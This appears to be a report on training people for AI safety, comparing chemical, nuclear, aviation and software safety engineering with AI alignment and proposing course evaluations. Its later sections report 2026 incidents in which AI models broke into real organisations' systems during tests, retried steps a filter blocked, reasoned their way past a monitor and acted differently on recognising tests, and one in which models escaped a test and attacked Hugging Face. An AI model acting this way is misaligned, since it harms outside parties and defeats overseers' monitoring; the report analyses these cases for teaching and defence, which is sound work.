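Selecting applicants has at least produced some tests of skill. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants to MATS took a marked test of research taste. The results included a separate label for applicants who had misused AI tools. *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes the five-hour research-engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI use for a MATS research stream they run jointly.

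Both tests are used for admission, so they don't measure what people learn afterwards. A programme could give a second version at the end, but its graduates might score higher just because they had practised the format or gained three months' experience. To separate these effects from the effect of the teaching, the programme would also have to test similar people who had not taken part.

General ratings by supervisors would be a weaker measure. MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in the ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work seems to give higher ratings on all four. In a test of learning, markers should therefore count specific things that a student did or didn't notice.

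### A trial that a university could run

This report proposes a trial for an elective with more qualified applicants than places. Harvard's course had 274 expressions of interest for about 65 places, so such demand is realistic. The lecturer would first decide which applicants are qualified. If 130 are, a lottery would give 65 a place this year and the other 65 a guaranteed place next year. Because the lottery decides who goes first, the two groups should differ in talent and motivation only by chance.

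All 130 would take the same 90-minute test before the lottery and a second version at the end of the course. Each version would be a short report claiming that a new glove agent is safe to release, with ten planted flaws. These might include:

- The agent practised on some of the shortages later used to test it.
- The report gives the new agent's success rate but not the old one's.
- The improvement is smaller than the usual difference between two training runs.
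- The authors chose the pass mark after seeing the results.
- The agent dealt with one supplier, but the conclusion covers all of them.

Students would get a point for each flaw they find and explain, and lose half a point for each sound passage they call faulty. Without the penalty, a student who had learned only to distrust everything would get full marks. Half the students would take version A first and half version B, in case one is easier. The markers would not know who had taken the course or which test came first.

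An AI model could probably find many of these flaws, so students should take the test under supervision and without AI. A separate part, closer to the work graduates will do, could give students an AI's list of supposed flaws, some of them wrong, and ask which are real.

A class of this size is large enough to detect a useful improvement. If the standard deviation of the scores is two points, a trial with 65 people in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Adjusting for scores on the first test would make the trial more sensitive. Marking 260 scripts at ten minutes each takes about 43 hours, or 87 if two people mark every script.

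A year after the lottery, just before the second group starts the course, everyone would take a third version to show whether the skill lasts. The researchers would also record what people are doing, using a survey and public sources such as LinkedIn and conference papers. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the definitions of success before anyone sees the data, and having the outcomes classified by someone who doesn't know who took part.

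The trial would be much less informative about careers. If 20 per cent of the people without a place went into safety work, about 43 per cent of those on the course would have to do so for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, the trial would need almost 300 people in each group, so four or five universities would have to pool their results.

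The researchers should compare everyone the lottery admitted, including those who drop out, with everyone it didn't, because the students who finish are a selected group too. They should also ask the people who are waiting what else they have studied. Some will watch the lectures online or take BlueDot's course, which would make the university course look less effective than it is.

### Is a lottery fair?

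The main objection to a lottery is that an outstanding applicant could lose a place by chance. Kidd also warned that a lottery could waste the time of MATS's mentors, who are scarce volunteers and choose their own fellows. Kidd believes AGI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters. These objections are serious for a research fellowship but apply less to a university course, which doesn't have to match each student with a mentor. Students who wait a year still get a place, unless they are about to graduate, and the lecturer could exempt those students from the lottery.

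The loss may also be smaller than it seems, because application scores predict later performance only roughly. In three MATS cohorts, they explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings. These figures cover only people who were admitted, and those admitted despite low scores may have had other strengths, so the scores may be better predictors than the figures suggest. Even so, an applicant ranked 65th is unlikely to be clearly better than one ranked 66th.

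A lecturer could admit the ten strongest applicants outright and hold the lottery for the rest, but the trial would then not measure the course's effect on the strongest, who may matter most. A commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit who has worked with ML4Good, another training programme, expects that the best three of 15 participants will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find a role in AI safety without the programme. This disagreement is hard to settle without including some of the strongest applicants in a lottery.

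Programmes that reject a lottery can still compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed out. If the cut-off is 70, people who scored 71 and 69 probably differ little except that one was offered a place. Thomas-Walters proposes using past application scores in this way, with consent or another proper legal basis, and checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Programmes could start immediately, but most would have to pool their data to have enough people near the cut-off. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and aims to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

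A department that teaches AI safety as a unit in a compulsory course has an easier way to measure what students learn. It could give half the lab groups the exercise on flawed objectives in week 3, test everyone in week 5, and give the other half the exercise in week 6. All students would still get the exercise, and the results would include students who did not choose to study AI safety.

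## How do established safety-critical engineering fields train their people?

AI safety courses are too new to have much of a record, but other engineering fields have trained people for dangerous work for decades. The table shows how four of them do it, mainly in the United States.

| Field | What people learn | Who needs a personal licence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | How chemical processes work and go wrong | Few of the engineers in a plant | An accreditor reviews degrees, and regulators inspect some plants |
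| Nuclear power | One plant's systems, procedures and emergencies | People who operate the reactor's controls | A federal regulator and an industry body |
| Aviation | Flying, teamwork and emergencies | Pilots, among others | Aviation authorities and their examiners |
| Software in dangerous machines | Finding hazards, safe design, testing | Usually nobody | The employer and an independent assessor |

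Chemical engineering is the most useful case for universities, because a single accident changed what its degrees have to teach.

### The T2 explosion

On 19 December 2007, a chemical reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida. The blast killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. T2 was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive.

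The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the root cause of the accident was T2's failure to recognise the danger of a runaway reaction, in which heat from the reaction speeds it up and produces still more heat.

The first step of T2's recipe heated itself once started, so at 182°C the operator would run water through a jacket around the reactor. That day the cooling probably failed. Above about 199°C the sodium in the mixture began to react with the solvent, far more violently than in the intended reaction. The owners probably didn't know about this second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had made about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel, but never above 193°C.

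The laboratory vessel was also too small to need cooling, so it did not show that the production reactor would. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume is 21 times as wide and tall. Its contents produce 9,300 times as much heat, but its walls have only about 440 times the area, so each patch of wall has to carry away 21 times as much heat.

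T2 had repeated warnings, as three of its first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly. Each time, the company adjusted the recipe and carried on. Because it changed the recipe in every one of those batches, it never isolated the cause. Later it made the batches a third larger without any recorded analysis of the risk. A design consultant had advised a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a process part by part and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure were too high, too low or absent. CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

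The owner who died had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and was active on the board that advised his university on its chemical engineering curriculum. But neither owner had worked with reactive chemicals before, and few degrees taught students to recognise the dangers of such chemicals. The two main federal programmes for preventing chemical accidents did not cover T2's process, so they did not require the company to analyse the hazards of that process.

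The CSB therefore asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and the accreditor ABET to make awareness of reactive hazards a requirement for bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering.

### What changed in chemical engineering degrees

In October 2011, ABET approved a new requirement that covered all the hazards of chemical processes. CSB (2012) commended AIChE and acknowledged that the requirement went further than the investigators had asked. The requirement is still in force. Under ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), students must learn to use science to design, analyse and control a process, and their courses must cover its hazards. Like ABET's planned criteria for AI degrees, the clause sets no minimum time for teaching the topic.

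Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, bring together four surveys of how many departments require a course on process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases:

| Survey | Departments that replied | Require a process safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
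| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

CSB gave a lower figure of 11 per cent for 2006. Both figures probably describe about 20 departments, which is 11 per cent of the 180 surveyed and roughly 21 per cent of the 102 that replied.

The share rose by six points in the six years to 2012 and by ten points in the next two, just after ABET's change. That timing suggests the requirement helped. But different departments answered each survey, and those that care about process safety were probably more likely to reply. Teaching materials and workshops for lecturers had also been spreading since the early 1990s.

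A department can satisfy ABET without a separate course on process safety. In 2023, 46 per cent of departments taught the subject only within other courses, 22 per cent taught it only in a required course, and 22 per cent did both. Ford and colleagues asked how well students were expected to master each skill. Departments with a required course expected greater mastery than those that taught the subject within other courses, and departments that did both expected the most. The answers show only what lecturers expected, because nobody tested the students.

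Anyone trying to add AI safety to a degree would recognize the lecturers' complaints. The curriculum was full, many lecturers had never worked in a plant, and students found it hard to imagine failures they had not seen. One lecturer described students who couldn't think of any way for liquid to flow backwards through a pipe, because the equations they had learned don't cover it.

Progress outside North America also looks limited. *Analysis of chemical engineering curriculum to improve process safety competency*, which examined universities in the top 300 of a 2019 world ranking, concludes that undergraduate degrees still don't cover process safety well enough.

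### Nuclear power: licences, simulators and five steps

At today's large American nuclear plants, everyone who operates the reactor's controls, except supervised trainees, needs a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). People who direct the operators need a senior licence. Candidates take an operating test and a written exam on reactor fundamentals and their own plant.

Much of the practice takes place on a simulator of the particular plant. The federal definition of such a simulator, which FindLaw reproduces, covers the control-room systems that operators use, including the consoles. The simulator must also allow trainees to follow the real plant's procedures. An operator can therefore practise responding to the loss of a cooling pump with the same switches they would use in an emergency.

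Under long-standing rules, a reactor operator's licence lasts six years, and operators repeat a requalification programme of up to two years throughout that time. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each cycle. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) describes examiners who support the initial exams and inspect requalification. Some of these details may soon change because the NRC is revising its operator licensing rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports a broader plan in September to remove outdated requirements for existing and new plants.

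US rules also prescribe how plants must design their training. The method, called the systems approach to training, has five steps. The cooling pump examples are this report's own:

1. **Analyse the job.** Instructors list everything an operator has to do when a cooling pump stops.
2. **Derive learning objectives from the analysis.** For example, the operator should start the standby pump within two minutes, using the written procedure.
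3. **Design and run the training around the objectives.** Trainees practise the procedure on the simulator, sometimes with a misleading alarm.
4. **Test whether trainees have mastered the objectives.** Each trainee has to start the pump in time without help.
5. **Revise the training according to how people perform on the job.** If several operators later reach for the wrong switch, the instructors look for a fault in the training.

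University courses often include the middle three steps. The first and last are rarer, because a lecturer seldom studies the job before writing the syllabus or hears how graduates perform in it. The first step also affects how often people need to practise. Operators start a routine pump every week but might go a whole career without a serious loss of cooling, so they need more simulator time for the emergency.

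Nuclear plants can show that they meet the training rules through accreditation by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, part of an organisation that the nuclear industry set up. The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft guide from July 2026, accepts this accreditation for current large reactors. The NRC keeps the power to inspect the programmes, which limits the risk of letting the industry accredit its own training.

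Some future plants may not need individually licensed operators. An optional set of rules for new reactors took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under these rules, a general licence can cover a plant's operators if its design can handle accidents without relying on people, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. These operators still need initial and continuing training based on the same systems approach, according to the eCFR section *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*.

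### Aviation: practice and incident reports

Airline pilots need a licence, plus a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft they fly. Throughout their careers, usually at least once a year, they return to a simulator to practise emergencies, such as an engine fire during take-off, while an examiner or instructor watches. Many of these emergencies would be too dangerous to practise in a real aircraft.

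Pilots also train in crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and decisions. Airlines developed it after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the problem. At Tenerife in 1977, a captain began his take-off in fog while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, but the captain carried on, and 583 people died. In the training, junior crew members practise challenging a captain, and captains practise listening to them.

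In a system safety course, an aircraft designer might take one function, such as braking on the runway, and ask what would happen if it failed, worked on one side only or came on during take-off. The answers determine how reliable the brakes have to be. For failures that could destroy a large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers often learn these methods after graduating, at work or in short courses. ABET requires aerospace degrees to cover modelling, simulation, computing and testing, but its aerospace-specific criteria don't mention hazard analysis.

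Aviation is unusually good at collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in the United States. NASA removes the names before sharing reports, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway therefore has a good reason to report it, and instructors can turn the report into an exercise. By contrast, T2 learned very little from the three near misses in its first ten batches.

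### Software in dangerous machines

Many software safety courses teach the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Earlier models had hardware locks that blocked the beam when the settings were dangerous. The designers of the Therac-25 removed these locks and relied on software, which contained errors that the locks had previously made harmless.

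The main international standard for such systems is IEC 61508. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system doing the right thing at the right time. Engineers decide how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, then assign it one of four integrity levels. For a function that is rarely needed, level 2 means it fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times when called on, and level 3 means between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000.

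IEC 61508 requires organisations to make sure that everyone responsible for safety work is competent, and to document this. They have to consider whether each person's training, knowledge, experience and qualifications suit the particular job. The check should be more rigorous when the danger is greater, the integrity level is higher or the design is more novel. But the standard does not require a licence or a particular degree, so employers mostly judge their own staff. Someone independent then has to assess the system's safety, and for the most dangerous systems the assessor has to be a separate organisation.

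Commercial training bodies offer voluntary certificates, and a few universities teach safety engineering in depth. The University of York in England has long offered a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering, which covers hazard analysis, software safety and safety cases. Many of its students already work in industry. ABET's accreditation criteria for ordinary software engineering degrees include requirements analysis, security, verification and validation, but not hazard analysis.

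### The methods these fields share

The simplest of these methods is failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and what would happen next. They then rate how severe and likely each failure is, and often how easy it is to detect. One entry for T2's reactor might be that the drain valve sticks open, water runs out of the cooling jacket and the mixture overheats. That valve had failed during production at least once before the accident. The method examines single parts thoroughly but can miss accidents that need several things to go wrong together.

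A fault tree starts from an accident, such as a reactor bursting, and works backwards through the events that could cause it, joined by AND or OR. The reactor bursts if the reaction runs away AND the pressure relief is insufficient. The reaction runs away if the supply valve sticks shut OR the drain valve sticks open OR scale blocks the pipe, and so on.

CSB listed six such faults, any one of which could have disabled T2's cooling. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring per batch (an invented figure), the chance of at least one occurring would be about six in 1,000 for a single batch, but 65 per cent over 175 batches, or a few years of production.

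Adding a second cooling system changes an OR into an AND, because now both have to fail. Suppose each system fails once in 100 times when needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 times.

Real barriers often share a cause of failure, however. Both cooling systems may use the same water main, or the same mechanic may have adjusted both valves wrongly. Say a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both. The shared failures then have a probability of 0.001, and each system fails independently with a probability of 0.009. The total is

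0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081,

or about once in 900 times. The pair is nearly 11 times less reliable than the first calculation suggested. By failure rate alone, it drops from level 3 of IEC 61508 to level 2.

Students can then try to improve the design. Adding a third identical system with the same shared cause of failure barely helps, because all three still fail together about one time in 1,000. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, means the pair fails only about one time in 1,700. Giving the second system its own water tank is therefore better than buying a third copy.

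Fault trees and failure mode analysis work best when accidents begin with something breaking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because accidents also happen when every part works as designed. Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. Next they draw who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. For the action "send water to the cooling jacket", the four possibilities look like this:

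| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when needed | No water flows when the mixture passes 182°C |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | Water flows while the reactor wall has a crack, and reaches the sodium |
| The timing or order is wrong | Water flows only after the second reaction has begun |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Water stops because a faulty thermometer gives a low reading |

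Finally, analysts look for reasons why each of these might happen, including human and organisational ones. At T2, the operating procedures in use had no instructions for a loss of cooling, although earlier versions had told operators which valves to open. A fault tree could include this omission, but STPA prompts analysts to look for it. STPA does not produce probabilities, and its results depend heavily on whether the analysts have drawn the control structure correctly.

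A safety case uses the results to argue that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The writer makes a claim, explains the reasoning and supplies evidence. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. For T2, the claim might have been that the reactor would survive a loss of cooling, with the 110 laboratory batches as evidence. A good examiner would ask how hot those tests had got, and the answer would show that they didn't support the claim.

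Examiners do not always question a safety case closely enough. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Courses should therefore give students practice in finding flaws in safety cases as well as writing them.

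### Does the training prevent accidents?

Showing that training changes behaviour is much easier than showing that it prevents accidents. A 2012 review of workplace safety training, led by Lynda Robson, found strong evidence that it improved how workers behaved, but too little evidence to say whether it reduced injuries and illness. Eduardo Salas and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about crew resource management in 2006. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently, but the studies could not establish an effect on safety. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much training contributed because aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control have also improved.

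Serious accidents are also too rare to reveal a small effect. The CSB had earlier counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, or about eight a year. At that rate, there would be about 39 in five years, give or take six by chance. If better degrees prevented a tenth of them, the total would fall by only four. Any effect would also take decades to reach full size, because at first most working engineers would have graduated before the curriculum changed.

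That delay is visible in a 2021 survey that Ford and colleagues cite of readers of a chemical engineering magazine. Forty per cent had received no process safety teaching as undergraduates, and 77 per cent felt what they had received was inadequate. Some had graduated decades earlier.

Accidents like T2's have continued. In May 2019, workers at a silicone plant in Waukegan, Illinois, accidentally put an incompatible chemical into a reactor. AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* (2022) describes how the mixture released hydrogen, which exploded and killed four people. A degree requirement can do only so much to prevent such accidents because many plant workers never take a degree, so this one doesn't show that the new requirement failed.

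Some critics doubt that education was the main problem even at T2. H2Tools, a website on hydrogen safety, calls the curriculum change a wise recommendation but asks why the company treated large bursts of heat as successes rather than as near misses it could learn from. Engineers who have been taught to recognise a near miss may still not stop production if their company depends on sales to buy its next raw materials, as T2 did.

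Training also can't make up for a design that its users don't understand. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and pushed each plane's nose down. Before the first crash, Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, so practicing the manual's procedures would not have taught pilots about it.

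For these reasons, safety engineers try not to rely on trained people alone. T2's reactor had a metal disk designed to burst and release the pressure at 400 pounds per square inch, a setting based on normal production. CSB calculated that a disk set at 75 would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction, before the second could start. The operators would not have needed to know about the second reaction, but whoever chose the disk would have needed the training to ask about it.

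## What can AI alignment take from safety engineering, and where does the comparison fail?

AI alignment now has test methods and some well-documented accidents, but few rules about who must use the methods or learn from the accidents. The table compares alignment with the established fields, mainly as they work in the United States.

| Feature | Established fields | AI alignment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
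| Agreed body of knowledge | Changes slowly, and degree criteria cover part of it | No shared definition of alignment, and readings date quickly |
| Accident records | Public investigations and confidential reports of near misses | Companies' own accounts and a few outside investigations |
| Standards | Detailed, such as IEC 61508 | None yet for the risks of general-purpose AI |
| Licensing | Pilots and reactor operators | None |
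| Independent assessment | Regulators can inspect without an invitation | Mostly by agreement with the developer |
| Simulators | Prepare people for emergencies | Mainly test models |
| Refresher training | Compulsory for pilots and reactor operators | Voluntary |
| Duty to report | Covers serious accidents | Laws in California and the EU cover some serious incidents |

Outside assessment of AI companies is developing quickly, but the companies still have a say in the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how, in October, the company opened its internal systems to METR, where all three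 reviewers work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a lot more private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact the review, but METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered. By contrast, the Chemical Safety Board did not need T2's permission to publish what it found.

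The closest thing to an accident investigation took place at OpenAI after its models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR spent six days on site without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, while the T2 investigators took more than a year.

Organizations are also starting to report near misses publicly. METR (2026) described two of its own, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. A neutral body could collect such reports, as NASA does from pilots.

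Simulators are probably the easiest feature for a university to copy. A lecturer could replay a glove-ordering agent's actions one at a time and have students decide when to stop it. Stopping too early would leave a ward without gloves, and stopping too late would waste the hospital's money.

### The 2026 test incidents as a teaching case

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents known that month, and the company found a fourth in August. In each test, a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the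 company that built the test environments. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

Students can analyse this with STPA even if they don't know how the models got in. They start by listing the losses to prevent, such as damage to outsiders. The hazard is that a model with attack skills and reduced safeguards can reach systems outside the exercise.

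Next they draw the control structure. Anthropic supplies the model and the instructions, Irregular builds the environment, and monitors or staff check what happens. The model belongs in the drawing as a controller too, because it decides whether to continue. The students then take one control action, "stop the test", and work through the four ways it could be unsafe:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
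|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when needed | The model attacks a real company and the test continues |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | Staff end the test but leave harmful software online |
| The timing is wrong | Staff discover the attack in old records months later |
| It stops too soon | A filter blocks one step, and the model tries a similar one |

The second example is invented. The others happened in the incidents or when Anthropic later reran parts of them.

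The last step is to find causes and turn them into requirements. Students can compare their answers with Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out rules for outside testers:

- Nobody had properly checked the connection. Testers should now verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated.
- The instructions contained a false claim, that the model had no internet access. Anthropic now wants an order, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if someone has set up the environment wrongly.
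- Some models couldn't reach the intended target and looked for another. Testers should confirm beforehand that the task is solvable.
- Staff generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A live monitor should now be able to end a test.

However, a monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, that one of its monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

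This is the same problem as two cooling systems that share a water main. Suppose a model acts recklessly in one test in 100 and a monitor misses a tenth of those cases (invented figures). If the failures are independent, reckless behaviour gets through in one test in 1,000. But if the model's excuse fools the monitor in half of the reckless cases, and the monitor misses a tenth of the rest, the figure is

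0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055,

or about one test in 180. The students' requirement might be that at least one monitor never sees the model's reasoning.

One possible cause was Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure, and a second version without those tasks. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Sealing the test environment would not have changed which version Anthropic released, so the control structure should include whoever makes that choice.

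### Was it the model or the environment?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it revised that diagnosis. It found recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regretted making strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

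The new diagnosis rests partly on experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Clear limits might therefore have been enough to stop Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 also needed different training.

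The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not as four separate model failures, because all four happened in tests from one supplier. This explains why the incidents happened where they did, but not why the models kept going. It also doesn't explain an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions.

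This report proposes teaching the case over two classes. For the first class, students would read only the July account, draw the control structure and write five requirements, each with a named person responsible and a way to check it. Then they would read the September account and revise their work. The lecturer would give marks for good revisions, so that students don't defend their first diagnosis just because they wrote it. The class should also note that both accounts come from the company that made the models. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which could give later classes a third account.

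### The case for teaching alignment as safety engineering

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Dobbe also draws on Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, to argue that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The glove agent, for example, reliably finds the lowest price, but that does not make it safe.

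Dobbe's chapter also gives four conditions for controlling a process safely, and the glove agent fails most of them:

- The controller needs a goal that includes safety limits. The agent's goal is a low price.
- It must be able to act on the process. The agent can place orders.
- It must be able to observe the process. The agent can't see what is in the storeroom.
- It needs a correct model of the process. The agent doesn't know that a ward can't use gloves of the wrong size.

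An alignment course would concentrate on the first condition. But a better goal wouldn't help much if the agent still couldn't see the storeroom.

Real accidents support this wider view. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares standard problems from AI safety research with what investigators found after failures. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on operators but rarely used it, and investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". A student who studied only the car's software would miss these organisational failures.

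Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to apply STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company whose own agents write its code. They identified three possible problems that tests of the model alone would not reveal. The documents named someone who could expand an agent's use but nobody who could restrict it. A company might install a new model overnight while its monitors were still set up for the old one. People who review an agent's code usually see the agent's explanation with it, so they may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

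Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that these problems occur at any particular company, and they say other analysts would probably draw the system differently. A class could use that variation by having two groups analyse the same company and explain why their lists differ. Carlucci and colleagues also used a language model to suggest ways control could fail. Students could likewise ask an AI for 20 suggestions and defend the five they keep.

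*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI borrow from established practice but leave out too much of it. Most of these cases are made when a model is ready for release, on the grounds that tests have found nothing dangerous enough to stop it. In other industries, the safety argument starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly, for example, relies on decisions engineers made throughout its development as well as on successful test flights.

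The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development. That is good practice, but the Nimrod review shows that experienced engineers can also write a case to confirm what they already believe. Students should therefore have to include the best evidence against their own claim.

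### Where the comparison strains

According to a talk at Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the main safety standards for cars, aircraft software and industrial control rely on engineers being able to write down what a system should do and predict how it will behave. Engineers can do neither for systems that learn from data. For example, nobody can list everything a hospital wants from an AI purchasing agent.

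But hazard analysis starts with what must not happen, such as a ward running out of any size of glove, so it doesn't need a complete list of what people want. *RL-STPA* (2026) keeps the steps of STPA and reinterprets them for systems trained by reward. The objection still limits what engineers can promise, because they can only guard against dangers they have thought of.

The problem gets worse when a system has no fixed use. Dobbe (2025) concludes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. This conclusion may be too strong, since some safeguards help in many settings, but it is a good reason to have students analyse one agent in one workplace.

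Unlike a valve, an AI system may also pursue aims of its own or behave differently when it recognises a test. One of the methods Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, and they acknowledge that this assumption would not hold for an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

STPA works better here, because a missing control action is unsafe whether the cause is a fault or a deliberate choice. Engineers have also dealt with machines that recognise tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and European regulators responded by also measuring emissions on the road. With an AI model, however, nobody may know which clues it uses to recognise a test.

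Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 and 33 per cent for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so the figures may not show what it would do in a real one. Safety engineering can identify which actions to prevent, but alignment research is needed to judge what such a test proves, and the safeguards of AI control are needed in case that judgement is wrong.

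Carlucci and colleagues point out that no catastrophic loss of control over AI has ever happened, so engineers can't calculate its probability from past cases. Accident-free tests provide only limited evidence of safety. If a disaster has probability *p* in each test, the chance of 1,000 tests without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.003. A thousand tests without a disaster therefore suggest only that the rate is below about three in 1,000. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion realistic tests without a disaster.

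Engineers have always had to analyse new designs before they failed, and hazard analysis exists for this purpose. They can also learn from smaller accidents, such as this summer's incidents. But their usual rule for deciding when a system is safe enough may not work here. In Britain, the rule is to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, in which case even a tiny probability could justify any expense. Engineers can tell a government what the risks are and how uncertain the estimates are, but whether to accept such a risk is a political decision.

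A final objection is that the methods will soon be out of date, because AI alignment moves faster than established fields. Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the incidents within about six weeks, and each new model can make old monitors unreliable.

The technical details date quickly, but a question such as "who can stop this, and how would they know they should?" applied to T2's reactor and will apply to next year's models. Universities can keep the questions and replace the examples. A safety case for one model is weak evidence about its successor, so companies should repeat the analysis whenever the model changes, not at fixed intervals.

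### Courses that join the two fields

A few courses already combine AI with safety engineering:

| Course | For whom | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| USC, AI system safety | People who know system and software safety | 4.5 days | $3,500 |
| York, AI and autonomous systems safety | Professionals and postgraduates | Three teaching days plus online study | £2,250 |
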